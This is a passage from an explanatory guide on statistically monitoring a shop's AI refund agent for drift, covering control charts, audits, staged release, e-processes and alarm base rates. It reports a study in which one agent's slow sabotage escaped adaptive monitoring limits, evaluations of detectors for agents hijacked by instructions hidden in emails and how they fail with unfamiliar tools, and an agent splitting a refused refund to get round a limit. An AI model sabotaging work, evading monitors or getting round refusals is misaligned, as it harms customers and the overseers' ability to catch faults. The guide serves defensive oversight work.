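The statistic grows with the number of calls, so in a large sample it will flag a change too small to matter. The table compares a trivial change with a serious one, in which a third of the policy checks have disappeared.

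| Later shares (look-ups, policy checks, photographs) | Chi-squared, 1,000 calls | Chi-squared, 100,000 calls | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51%, 30%, 19% | 0.7 | 70 | 0.0001 |
| 50%, 20%, 30% | 83 | 8,333 | 0.010 |

The agent's use of tools in the first row is practically the same as in the baseline. With 1,000 calls the test finds nothing unusual, but with 100,000 it gives overwhelming evidence of a change. Both results are correct, because the test measures how confident one can be that the shares have changed at all, not whether the change is large enough to matter.

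The last column shows the size of the change, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, the shop averages the old and new shares, finds the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each set from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when the two periods have no tools in common. It stays finite even when the agent uses a tool that never appeared in the baseline.

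A divergence of 0.010 means little to most people, so the shop should also set a limit in plain terms before it looks at the data. For example, it could investigate if the share of refunds with a policy check falls by five percentage points and the test indicates that the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Counting refunds rather than calls also makes the observations closer to independent, because the agent's calls on one refund depend on each other.

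The baseline shares are also estimates. If the baseline contains only as many calls as the new sample, the simple chi-squared statistic will be about twice as large as it should be when nothing has changed. The shop should then use the two-sample version of the test.

### Many measures and many agents

Suppose the shop tracks five measures in each of four action categories and tests each one weekly, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a week is

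1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The shop would have a false alarm in about two weeks out of three even if its agent never changed. The figure is probably lower because some measures are correlated. For example, a refund of the wrong amount can lead to both a reversal and a bad rating.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of any false alarm in a week returns to about 5%. But this makes real changes harder to detect. The alarm threshold for weekly reversals rises from eight to 11, so the chance of catching a doubled rate in a given week falls from 55% to 18%.

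The shop could instead require a result of eight or more in two consecutive weeks. This measure would give a false alarm about once in 430 weeks, and a doubling would take about 5.1 weeks to detect. Both figures are slightly better than with a single limit of 11. The shop can also set high alarm limits for most measures and a lower one for the few that track failures that would do real damage.

The same difficulty arises with many agents. A supplier that runs the refund agent for 100 shops like this one, each with its own CUSUM at threshold 4, would get two or three false alarms a week. To make false alarms a hundred times rarer, or one in 39 weeks, it would have to raise the threshold to about 8.5. Detecting a doubling at one shop would then take about 950 refunds instead of 380. The supplier can detect a fault that affects every shop at once, such as one caused by a bad software update,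 much faster by also monitoring all the refunds together.

### Adjusting for the workload

In December, more parcels go missing, and the shop has to reverse 6% of these refunds, against 1% of those for broken goods. If missing parcels rise from a fifth of refunds to two fifths, the expected number of reversals in a week of 200 is

120 × 1% + 80 × 6% = 6

With the usual limit of ten, the shop would have a false alarm in about 8% of such weeks, ten times as often as before. The reversals are real, but they come from a workload shift rather than drift. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* describes the same problem in surgery, where an ordinary CUSUM may raise an alarm because a surgeon's patients are different, even though the surgeon's performance hasn't changed.

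The shop can recalculate the limit for the claims it actually received. For this December week, the three-sigma limit is about 13.2, so 14 reversals would trigger an alarm. Adjustment can also reveal drift when few reversals are expected. In a week when all 200 refunds were for broken goods, the shop should expect two reversals, and the adjusted limit would be about 6.2. Eight reversals would be well above that limit but would not trigger an alarm on the ordinary chart.

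For a CUSUM, Steiner and Woodall adjust the score of each case. If *p* is the expected reversal rate for that kind of claim and the shop wants to detect a doubling of the odds, *w* is ln(2 ÷ (1 + *p*)) for a reversal and −ln(1 + *p*) for a sound refund. (At rates this low, doubling the odds is almost the same as doubling the rate.)

| Kind of claim | Expected reversals | *w* for a reversal | *w* for a sound refund |
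|---|---|---|---|
| Broken goods | 1% | 0.683 | −0.010 |
| Missing parcel | 6% | 0.635 | −0.058 |

A reversal counts slightly more against the agent on an easy claim than on a hard one, and a sound refund counts about six times as much in its favour on a hard claim as on an easy one. More missing parcels therefore don't raise the score by themselves.

The threshold may still need adjusting. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* reports that patient mix can significantly affect how often even an adjusted chart raises false alarms. *CGR-CUSUM* advises recalculating the limits after any major change in the mix.

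The adjustment is only as accurate as the expected rates it uses. Cordier and colleagues estimated theirs from a separate set of operations, using facts such as the patient's age, other illnesses and the urgency of the surgery. The shop has only 12 reversals among its 200 refunds for missing parcels, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%, which makes its December limit quite rough.

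The shop can safely adjust for facts that were settled before the agent acted, such as the product, the courier or the complaint the customer chose on a form. But adjusting for a category the agent assigns could hide drift. For example, an agent that decides which claims count as missing parcels might start to include broken goods. The expected number of reversals would then rise along with the actual number.

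### What AWS recommends

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes two pieces of guidance that recommend this kind of monitoring. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent, including how often it selects each tool, how often it escalates to a person and how many tasks it completes. It tells operators not to rely on fixed thresholds alone, because a gradual change may never cross one. It also tells them to display alarms alongside software release dates and to match the response to the type of problem. For example, an unusual response time triggers an automated investigation, unusual behaviour goes to a person, and anything relevant to security is escalated immediately.

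*RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, part of AWS's guidance on responsible AI, recommends baselines from real operation that cover busy and quiet periods and seasonal variation. It lists control charts and change-point detection among the methods for detecting drift.

Most of this advice is sensible, and treating alarms differently by severity would spare the shop's staff some needless work. But the advice comes from a vendor and doesn't show that the methods work on agents. Both documents direct readers to AWS's own monitoring products, and neither reports how often the recommended methods catch real drift or raise false alarms.

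The recommended period is also short for rare faults. In two weeks the shop would pay 400 refunds and expect to reverse eight, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Four weeks would be enough to establish how often the agent checks the policy, but not to capture a seasonal pattern.

AWS also advises operators to keep updating the baseline, weekly for agents still under development and monthly or less often for stable ones, so that legitimate changes don't keep raising alarms. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested this idea on a simulated group of five agents that learned by questioning one another. When the alarm limits were fixed during an early period, the agents' learning set off repeated alarms. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps avoided this.

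The researchers then had one agent begin to sabotage its answers. When the sabotage built up over ten steps, the updated limits detected it clearly. When it built up to the same level over 800 steps, the limits moved with it, and the group's behaviour stayed mostly within them while the other agents' accuracy declined. Helm and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow sabotage. The shop's agent keeps no memory of earlier cases and its configuration hasn't changed, so it has little legitimate reason to behave differently. While that remains true, the shop is better off with a fixed baseline.

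## Detecting drift when normal behaviour is not yet known

Suppose the shop now lets the agent pay refunds under $50 by itself. The old reversal rate of 2% reflected the work of the agent and its reviewers together, so it no longer describes normal behaviour. The new record will contain 40 refunds after a day and 200 after a week, and some customers take up to two weeks to report a wrong refund. For most of the first month, the shop will have no baseline reliable enough for a control chart.

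More data won't fully solve the problem, because any fault present from the first day becomes part of the new baseline. Suppose reviewers used to catch second claims for orders that the shop had already refunded, but the agent never checks for them. Once it works alone, 4% of its refunds are duplicates. That rate becomes part of the baseline, so a later month with the same rate looks normal. If the agent began to check for earlier refunds, the improvement would set off the alarm.

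*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) points out that no method can realistically detect a change that happens right at the start, because the data look the same as if nothing had changed. This applies to any method that compares an agent only with its own earlier behaviour. Finding a fault that was there from the first day requires another standard, such as a person's judgment, a comparison group or a rule.

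Some commercial products nevertheless start learning what is normal with an agent's first run. *Beyond evals* (Bokil, 2026) describes one that Optimizely, a marketing software company, built for its customers' agents. The product first collects data from successful runs without intervening, then flags unusual runs, and only later stops or corrects them. This order avoids stopping agents needlessly. But if an agent skips a step from its first run onward, the product will treat the omission as normal. Learning only from successful runs excludes faults that spoil the result but not faults that leave it intact, and Bokil's main argument for the product is that good results can hide bad behaviour. The article gives no figures on how often the product catches real faults.

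An agent can also be consistent and wrong. Weber and Taneja replaced an agent's reasoning on repeated database questions with fixed scripts. The scripts gave the same output in all 456 repeats, but on 26% of test inputs near the edge of what they covered, they handled requests they should have left to the agent. Comparing the scripts' steps with the agent's would have missed 11 of 13 such failures, however strict the comparison.

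### Shadow running

The shop can collect some evidence before the promotion by shadow running, in which the agent decides on real cases but its decisions don't take effect. The approval step already works much like this for single refunds, but the shop hasn't yet seen the agent work through a whole case, from reading the complaint to booking the courier. To see this, the shop could give the agent a copy of its tools in which the payment tool returns "paid" without paying anyone, and let the agent finish the case while staff handle the same case for real.

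*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested this approach on software updates for embodied agents, such as robots. In each round, shadow running revealed 8 cases of unstable retrying and an average of 17 departures from policy that isolated tests had missed. The isolated tests had already found most of the stalls and every case in which an update made the agent worse at recovering from failures. An operator should therefore use both methods, starting with isolated tests because they need fewer resources.

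Shadow running assumes that the case would have gone the same way if the agent had acted. This assumption is reasonable up to the agent's first message to the customer. If the agent asks for a photograph, nobody receives the request, and the shop has to invent the reply or end the case there. The shop also can't observe late complaints, or whether faster refunds lead customers to ask for more. When the agent and the staff disagree, somebody has to decide who was right, because staff also make mistakes.

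### Staged release

In a staged release, sometimes called a canary release, the agent's actions take effect in a small share of cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after shadow running and recommends full release only once the operator has tested the monitoring and the rollback procedure.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets sensible conditions for this stage. The operator limits the agent's permissions and share of the work, decides in advance what will end the trial, and gives someone the authority to end it. The agent must not change during the trial, so that the operator is still monitoring the version it tested. The paper suggests that live release may be suitable for an agent that only reads and summarises, while shadow running or approval may be better for one that alters records.

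The shop could reasonably give the refund agent a live trial, although this advice may rule one out because the agent pays out money. If the agent pays a random tenth of refunds without human approval, it will make about 20 payments in the first week, each under $50, so the shop would risk at most about $1,000 to see how real customers respond. The same argument wouldn't justify a live trial for address changes, where the possible harm has no such limit.

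The shop will learn little from those 20 payments about how often the agent is wrong. If 6.8% of its refunds are faulty, as the shop's earlier record suggests, there is a 24% chance that all 20 will be correct. Even a faultless week would rule out only fault rates above about 14%. A small trial also can't reveal problems that depend on scale, such as customers telling each other that the shop pays instantly.

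Changes in the work also make the results harder to interpret. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that when a new model is released, conditions may be changing while the operator compares the two versions. If the trial begins in the week before Christmas, the shop can't tell from the trial group alone whether a high fault rate comes from the agent or the season.

### Keeping a random fifth under approval

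When a shop lets an AI agent pay refunds without approval, a later rise in the fault rate could come from the lack of approval or from a change in workload. The shop can separate the two by still requiring approval for a random fifth of refunds, so that reviewers approve about eight a day and the agent pays about 32 alone. If a courier damages more parcels in December, both groups receive more of these claims, and both fault rates are affected. If only the refunds without approval get worse, the cause is probably the lack of approval.

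Software should randomly assign each customer to a group when they first write in. If staff chose, they would probably keep the difficult cases for themselves, and the agent's group would look better than it should. Assigning by customer rather than by refund also keeps both halves of a split claim in the same group.

The shop should compare refunds as the agent first proposed them, not the two groups' reversal rates, because reviewers remove faults from only one group before payment. Someone who doesn't know which group each refund came from could read 200 from each group and count the faulty ones. If the fault rate is 6.8% with approval and twice that without, the shop has about a 60% chance of noticing the difference after 25 working days.

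Measures that software can take from every refund are more sensitive. Suppose individual refunds typically differ from the average by about $10. With 200 refunds in one group and 800 in the other, the average proposals would rarely differ by more than $1.60 by chance. If the agent offered $21 on average without approval and $18 with it, the shop would very probably notice within the month.

A test that finds no significant difference between two groups doesn't establish that they are alike, because it may have too little data. Weber and Taneja, who propose comparing new and old versions of an agent's procedures on live work, avoid this problem by testing for non-inferiority. The operator states beforehand how much worse a result it would accept, and the new version passes only if the data rule out anything worse. Suppose the shop would accept a fault rate up to 3 percentage points higher,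 and the reader finds 14 faulty refunds out of 200 with approval and 16 out of 200 without. The difference is only one point, but its 95% interval runs from about 4 points fewer faults to 6 points more. Because the interval includes increases of more than 3 points, the agent hasn't passed yet and the shop needs more data.

This comparison misses anything that affects both groups equally, such as a silent change to the model. It also works less well if the agent keeps notes, because a reviewer's correction in one group may improve its decisions in the other. The approval step itself can create differences between the groups. For example, customers who wait an hour for a reviewer may write again, which gives the agent a second message to handle.

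### Random audits

Staff can also check refunds after the agent has paid them. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running a company with agents, includes an autonomy level that works this way, between human approval of every action and full independence. The agent acts alone, and a person checks a sample of its actions.

A larger shop's agent might pay 400 refunds a day. An auditor who reads a random 5% of them checks 20 a day, or 100 in a five-day week. If three of the 100 are faulty, the estimated fault rate is 3%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 8.5%. This rules out a disastrous rate such as 15%, but the agent could still be getting one refund in 50 wrong, or one in 15. To estimate a 3% rate to within about one percentage point either way, the auditor would have to read roughly 1,100 refunds, which would take 11 weeks.

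An audit's precision depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of refunds checked. A 5% audit at the mug shop would produce only ten checks a week, so the shop would have to check half its refunds to reach 100 a week. Auditors, like reviewers, miss some faults. If they catch three quarters of them, three faults found in 100 checks imply a fault rate of 4%.

**Auditors shouldn't read only suspicious cases.** An auditor who reads refunds that software has flagged as unusual will find more faults per hour than one who reads at random, but can't work out the overall fault rate from the flagged refunds alone. Suppose the larger shop's software flags 100 of its 2,000 weekly refunds, and 20 of these are faulty. Another 40 of the 1,900 unflagged refunds are also faulty, so the true fault rate is 60 in 2,000, or 3%. An auditor who read only the flagged refunds might report 20%,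 or divide the 20 faults by all 2,000 refunds and report 1%.

It is better to sample from both groups and weight the results. If the auditor reads 50 flagged and 50 unflagged refunds and finds ten faults in the first group and one in the second, the weighted estimate is

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%

An unweighted count of the faults would give 11%. The weighted estimate is about right, but almost two thirds of it comes from one faulty refund in the unflagged group. If the auditor had found a second one there, the estimate would have been 4.8%.

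A purely random sample, by contrast, contains few faults to learn from. Jarmak gives the example of testing an automatic grader on a typical sample of 100 items, only two of which have defects. If the grader misses one, its measured detection rate falls from 100% to 50%. The shop could therefore estimate its fault rate from a random sample and read flagged refunds separately to find out what kinds of fault exist.

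Automatic scores can also direct auditors away from important faults. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied a system in which a cheap AI judge scores every answer and an expensive one scores a sample, and simulated a decline in quality that the cheap judge couldn't detect. One rule that used the cheap scores to choose the sample missed the decline entirely. Another detected it only by sending so many answers to the expensive judge that the cost was almost 90% of what it would have been if that judge had scored every answer.

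Because the decline affected only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it when it was mild, even with 30% of answers sampled. Monitors that tracked each topic separately did detect it at the same sampling rates. The mug shop should therefore label its audited refunds by type of claim, though with 100 checks a week it could track only two or three types.

If the auditor is itself an AI model, the shop can check it for changes by having it score old refunds again. Li had an AI judge re-score a fixed set of items at regular intervals, all of which people had already judged, and detected an unannounced change in the judge's version in all 60 runs.

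### Borrowing evidence from similar agents

When the shop has made only a few checks of its agent, it can add evidence from agents that do similar work and treat that evidence as if it came from earlier checks of its own agent. Statisticians call this starting point a prior.

estimated fault rate = (prior faults + new faults) ÷ (prior actions + new actions)

Suppose the shop decides that the records of similar agents are worth 2 faults in 100 actions, and its own first 20 checks find one fault. By themselves, the 20 checks suggest a fault rate of 5%, with an interval from about 1% to 24%, which is almost useless. The combined estimate is

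(2 + 1) ÷ (100 + 20) = 2.5%

Its interval runs from about 0.5% to 6%. The shop gets this precision by assuming the other agents are comparable. If they aren't, the estimate will be wrong despite its precision.

Comparing the agent with its own record under review would badly mislead the shop. Suppose the agent's true fault rate without approval is 10%, and 100 checks find ten faults. If the shop uses the old record of 20 reversals in 1,000 refunds as its prior, it will estimate a fault rate of 30 in 1,100, or 2.7%. With the smaller prior of 2 in 100, the estimate would be 12 in 200, or 6%, which is closer but still too low.

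Too much borrowed evidence slows detection even when it comes from the right source. *A first look at the performances of a Bayesian chart* (2015) describes an industrial control chart that combines past and new data. When the chart began with all the earlier data, it signalled no change in the 15 later samples. When it began with only the ten most recent earlier samples, it signalled the change at the tenth later sample in one version and the fifth in another. These are single examples from one dataset, but the shop's figures have the same pattern.

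*A semi-empirical Bayesian chart to monitor Weibull percentiles* (2013) takes a more favourable view. It proposes a similar chart for short production runs and reports good detection even with poor priors and small samples. The two views can be reconciled, because a wrong prior does little damage if it is given little weight. The mug shop should therefore give borrowed evidence the weight of perhaps 50 or 100 checks, however large the original record was. It should also choose the comparison group before it has any results.

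It should also decide when to abandon the prior. If the true fault rate were 2%, four or more faults in the first 20 checks would occur less than once in 1,000 times. If this happened, it would be sensible to conclude that the other agents were a poor comparison. Averaging in their data anyway would give an estimate of 5%, which would make an alarming start look acceptable.

### Control charts that begin without a baseline

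A self-starting control chart learns the normal level while it monitors. Lombard (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, explains that such a chart needs a warm-up of as few as three observations and then updates its estimates with each new one. Its false alarms are as rare as if the operator had known the true values from the start, as long as each restart begins with a fresh warm-up.

Lombard's account concerns measurements such as weights or amounts. For outcomes that are either faulty or sound, *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) describes a method that needs no estimate of the normal rate. Suppose the shop's first 100 checks found 3 faults and the next 100 found 10. If the fault rate hadn't changed, each of the 13 faults would have been equally likely to fall in either half. The chance that three or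 fewer would fall in the first half is about 4%, whatever the fault rate is.

The shop wouldn't know where to divide the record, so the method tries every possible division and keeps the one where the two parts differ most clearly. It repeats this after each new check. With so many comparisons, 4% is weak evidence. Ross and colleagues used simulations to find how strict the threshold must be to keep false alarms about 500 observations apart.

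They then measured how long the method takes to detect a rise in the fault rate from 10% to 20%.

| Method | Change after 50 observations | Change after 300 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Self-starting method | 163 | 56 |
| CUSUM with the exact rates | 44 | 44 |
| CUSUM designed for 20% to 30% | 497 | Not tested |

With 300 earlier observations, the self-starting method detects a change almost as fast as a CUSUM set to the exact rates, but with 50 it takes nearly four times as long. An ordinary CUSUM with slightly wrong rates does far worse than either, which is a good reason not to guess a baseline in the first month. The delays would also be longer for the shop, because a rise from 2% to 4% is much harder to detect than one from 10% to 20%.

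Since these charts can only detect changes, they would never flag the duplicate refunds that began on the first day. They can also stop signalling a change after detecting it. According to *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017), a self-starting CUSUM eventually returns to an apparently normal state after a change, because its estimate of normal moves towards the new level. If staff wait a few weeks to investigate an alarm, the chart may look normal by then.

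### Tests that the shop can check at any time

Shop managers will probably look at the first month's figures every day. With ordinary statistics, each look adds another chance of a false result. Li reran a common test, with a 5% chance of error, after every new observation, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing changed. A false result can also favour the agent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes a team that watches a dashboard and releases its agent as soon as the number looks good enough.

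An e-process avoids this problem by treating the evidence as a series of bets. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent's fault rate is above 7%, roughly the level it expected, and is particularly worried that it might be 14%. It starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and updates it after each audited refund:

- If the refund was faulty, multiply the stake by 0.14 ÷ 0.07 = 2.
- If it was sound, multiply the stake by 0.86 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 0.925.

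If the true rate is exactly 7%, the bets are fair, because 0.07 × 2 + 0.93 × 0.925 ≈ 1. The stake then does not grow on average, and at lower fault rates it shrinks on average. A $1 stake in a fair game has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The shop can therefore check the stake after every refund and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm. In general, as *CELEUS* (2026) states, an operator that accepts a false alarm probability of α should raise the alarm when the stake reaches 1 ÷ α.

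Seven faults in the first 29 checks would raise the stake to 2⁷ × 0.925²² ≈ $23 and set off the alarm. Six would raise it to only about $11. On average, the alarm will come after about 100 checks if the agent's true fault rate is 14%, and after about 40 if it is 20%.

The e-process can detect a fault present since the first day, because the 7% comes from the shop, not from the agent's record. But it detects later changes poorly. After 100 sound refunds, the stake would have shrunk to about $0.0004, and it would take 16 faults in a row to reach $20. *E-detectors* (2022) addresses this by combining many such tests that start at different times, so that good early results don't delay a later alarm.

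The guarantee also requires that the chance of a fault on the next refund, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 7%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* warns that a correct average isn't enough. Suppose 7% of refunds are faulty overall, but the agent gets all ten refunds for one damaged van wrong. The stake would double with each fault and pass $20 at the fifth. The shop can reduce this problem by auditing only one refund per case.

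**Confidence sequences** give a range for the fault rate instead of an alarm. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable only if the shop fixes the number of checks beforehand. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after each observation, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate, so the shop can look at the results every day and stop at any time. The intervals are wider, however. For 3 faults in 100 checks, one standard construction gives about 0.2% to 13%, compared with 1% to 8.5% for the ordinary interval.

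Shekhar and Ramdas also use these ranges to detect a change when the starting rate is unknown. They calculate one range forwards from the first observation and another backwards from the latest, and raise an alarm when the two no longer overlap. As with a self-starting chart, this works only if the change comes late enough for the first range to be fairly narrow.

An operator can set up such tests to ignore harmless changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should raise an alarm only when a change significantly worsens performance. The mug shop's e-process works this way, since longer messages or different products don't affect it unless more refunds are faulty.

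The shop may also want to change its audits partway through, for example to read more refunds for missing parcels after a bad Tuesday. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), tests based on bets remain valid when the operator hasn't fixed the sampling in advance. The 7% limit must then hold for every kind of refund the shop might choose. If refunds for missing parcels normally have a 15% fault rate, concentrating on them would produce an alarm even if the overall rate was within the limit.

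### Limits that come from the task

The shop can judge some actions without any data, because it knows what a refund agent should need to do. It can write rules for these actions before the agent's first payment, and hold any action that breaks one until a person has reviewed it.

| Limit | What it could stop on the first day | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total refunds of $1,000 a day | A fault that pays every refund twice | A few dishonest $15 claims a day |
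| Access only to the customer's own order and the refund policy | A search through other customers' emails | A misreading of the right order |
| A person's approval for the first use of any tool | An attempt to issue a gift card | Misuse of the ordinary payment tool |
| A person's approval for a new attempt after a refusal | Two $45 refunds in place of a refused $90 one | A wrong refund that nobody refused |

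The spending cap needs only an approximate figure. If the agent pays 32 refunds a day on its own at an average of $18, it spends about $580, so a cap of $1,000 allows for a busy day but stops spending before it doubles. Optimizely's product similarly limits the length of a run. Bokil describes a run that went wrong and was stopped after 15 steps, when it might otherwise have continued to 200.

The rule about first use has to start from a list of tools that the job requires. If the shop instead approved every tool the agent used in its first week, it would again be treating the agent's faults as normal. The rule about new attempts will sometimes stop a harmless action, such as correcting a mistyped order number. These interruptions should be rare enough for a person to review each one.

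Like the $50 ceiling, all four rules would allow an agent to accept every false claim for a broken mug. Rules about single actions also miss harm that builds up over several steps, and *SafetyDrift* (2026) provides some evidence of how much. In its tests, a monitor that checked each step separately for dangerous patterns detected 44.7% of violations. A model that estimated from the sequence of steps so far whether the agent was heading for a violation detected 94.7%, with false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs.

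The percentages are consistent with only 38 unsafe and 34 safe runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The better method also had to be fitted to earlier runs. A shop with a new agent has none, so on the first day it has to rely mainly on the simple rules.

### The refund agent's first month

The shop orders these methods according to how much data each one needs. Before the promotion, it can spend a week running whole cases in shadow mode and fix any faults that appear. It then freezes the agent's configuration, switches on the task limits and names someone who can stop the trial. It also records the fault rate it expects, which is about 7%.

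| Working days | Share of refunds the agent pays alone | Refunds paid alone | Of these, audited at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10% | 20 | All 20 |
| 6 to 10 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 11 to 20 | 80% | 320 | 100 |

In the first week, the task limits provide most of the protection, and an auditor reads every refund that the agent pays alone. The e-process starts with the first of those refunds. The shop can use evidence from similar agents to judge whether one fault in 20 is surprising, but it shouldn't rely on that evidence to widen the trial, because the 20 refunds have barely tested whether it applies to this agent.

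From the second week, the auditor reads a random sample. Other staff can read refunds that look suspicious, but the shop keeps those results out of the fault rate. By the end of the month the auditor will have read 170 refunds, which takes less than six hours at two minutes each. If the agent's fault rate is 20%, the alarm should come in the second week, and if it is 14%, in the third. If it is 9%, the month will probably end without an alarm, and the shop would have no clear evidence that the agent is somewhat worse than it expected.

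Reviewers still approve the remaining refunds, so the shop can compare the two groups throughout. It should compare them separately for each stage and then combine the results. The share of refunds that need approval falls from 90% to 20%, so the group with approval contains mostly early requests and the other group mostly late ones. If the shop pooled the whole month, a workload shift in the third week would look like an effect of removing approval.

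A self-starting chart becomes useful from about day 11, when the share stops changing. The shop can apply it to measures available for every refund, such as the amount and whether the agent checked the policy. Reversals can be charted last, because customers have two weeks to complain. By day 20, those two weeks have passed for only the 120 refunds that the agent paid alone in the first ten days.

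Before the shop uses this month's record as its new baseline, someone should sort the faults from the audit by type. If several are duplicate refunds, the shop should list these as a known fault to fix, with a target of zero. Otherwise the new baseline will include them, and the next 40 duplicates will look normal.

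## What an alarm shows, and when to reduce autonomy or reset the baseline

By the end of the first month, the shop has the start of a new baseline and several methods that can raise an alarm. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but it may be false. How often alarms are false depends on the monitor's accuracy and, less obviously, on how rare the harm is.

### When harm is rare

Suppose 1 in 10,000 sessions is harmful, where a session is one run of an agent on a task. A monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the others. The table shows what to expect in a million sessions.

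| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, which is 0.9%, or one in 112. The monitor is wrong about just 1% of harmless sessions, but there are almost 10,000 of those for every harmful one. If *b* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, then:

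share of alarms that are real = *b s* ÷ (*b s* + (1 − *b*) *f*)

A monitor that caught every harmful session would raise this share only to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate *f* from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. An operator worried about rare harms should therefore ask a vendor about false alarms before asking how many attacks the product catches.

Even so, the alarms are useful. A flagged session is about 89 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and only about one in 99,000 unflagged sessions is harmful. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, staff will spend about 19 hours for every harmful session they find. That is worthwhile if the harm is a deleted customer database, but not if it is a wrong $18 refund.

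A second monitor can reduce the number of alarms staff have to read. If it were as accurate as the first, made its mistakes independently, and checked only the flagged sessions, it would pass on 81 harmful sessions and about 100 harmless ones. Staff would then have 181 alarms to read instead of 10,089, but the two monitors together would miss nine more harmful sessions than the first alone. Monitors that read the same log tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should use different evidence, such as the payment records.

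The shop pays about 10,000 refunds a year, so at the same rates it would have one harmful refund and about 100 false alarms a year, or two false alarms a week. If every alarm led to an automatic demotion, the agent would hardly ever work alone. Holding the flagged refund until somebody has read it takes only a few minutes and is a much more sensible response to such weak evidence.

Alarms about drift have the same problem. The shop's CUSUM, with its threshold at 4, raises a false alarm about every 39 weeks. If the reversal rate really doubles once every two years, the shop will have nearly three false alarms for each real one. With the threshold at 5, about half of its alarms will be real. An alarm soon after the supplier replaces the model is more likely to be real than one in a month when nothing changed, so the shop should check its change log first.

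### Tests of detectors on rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

Harm is usually far more common in published tests than in practice. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of software that checks records of agents' actions for signs of hijacking or other abnormal behaviour. An agent is hijacked when instructions hidden in something it reads, such as an email, redirect it to an attacker's goal. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

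They then ran their own tests on two collections of agent sessions. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. AgentDojo provides recorded runs of five models. The researchers trained several detectors on AgentDrift, fixed the alarm thresholds without using the test data, and calculated how the detectors would perform if between 1% and 10% of sessions contained a successful attack. They also tested AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor in which a language model judges whether each action serves the user's request.

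The table shows three of the results on AgentDrift at an attack rate of 2%. The ranking score is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Ranking score | Attacks caught | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of tools used, plus general behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 203 | 7.6% |
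| Order of tool calls, plus general behaviour | 0.936 | 68% | 58 | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with an open model | 0.856 | 85% | 233 | 7.3% |

Despite the first detector's score of 0.879, an analyst using it would read about 12 false alerts for every real one. If the attack rate were 0.1%, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

The false alarm rate also depends on what the harmless sessions look like. The first detector flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of harmless ones that resembled attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 11.7% of alerts would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A shop whose honest customers often make odd requests should expect more false alarms than a vendor's figures indicate.

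Unfamiliar tools made the detectors much worse. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of tools so that the detectors could not recognise them. With every tool hidden, the first detector flagged 66% of harmless sessions, up from 19%, and the second flagged 74%, up from 4.5%. When about half the tool calls were unfamiliar, the first detector was no better than a simpler one that did not use tool information. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely solved the problem for the second detector, whose false alarm rate then stayed between 5% and 7%.

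If alerts multiply the day after the shop connects its agent to a new stock system, the detector may have become less reliable while the agent's behaviour stayed the same. The shop should rerun the detector on sessions that staff have already checked, or retrain it, before concluding that the agent has drifted.

No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. One that used the full text of each session scored 0.999 on AgentDrift, apparently because it detected traces of how the data was generated. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither collection, scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. But at a 2% attack rate, only 9.6% of its alerts on AgentDojo would be real with the open model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32% would be real on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

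The exact percentages may not carry over to other agents, since one collection is synthetic and the other has only 392 harmless sessions. The tests also covered hijacking rather than drift. But the effect of attacks being rare is a matter of arithmetic, so it would apply to any detector. The shop can measure its own false alarm rate by running a detector on the sessions behind its 1,030 old proposals, almost all of which are probably free of attacks. If the detector flags 200 of them, staff should expect about eight alerts a day.

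### When there are no severe alerts

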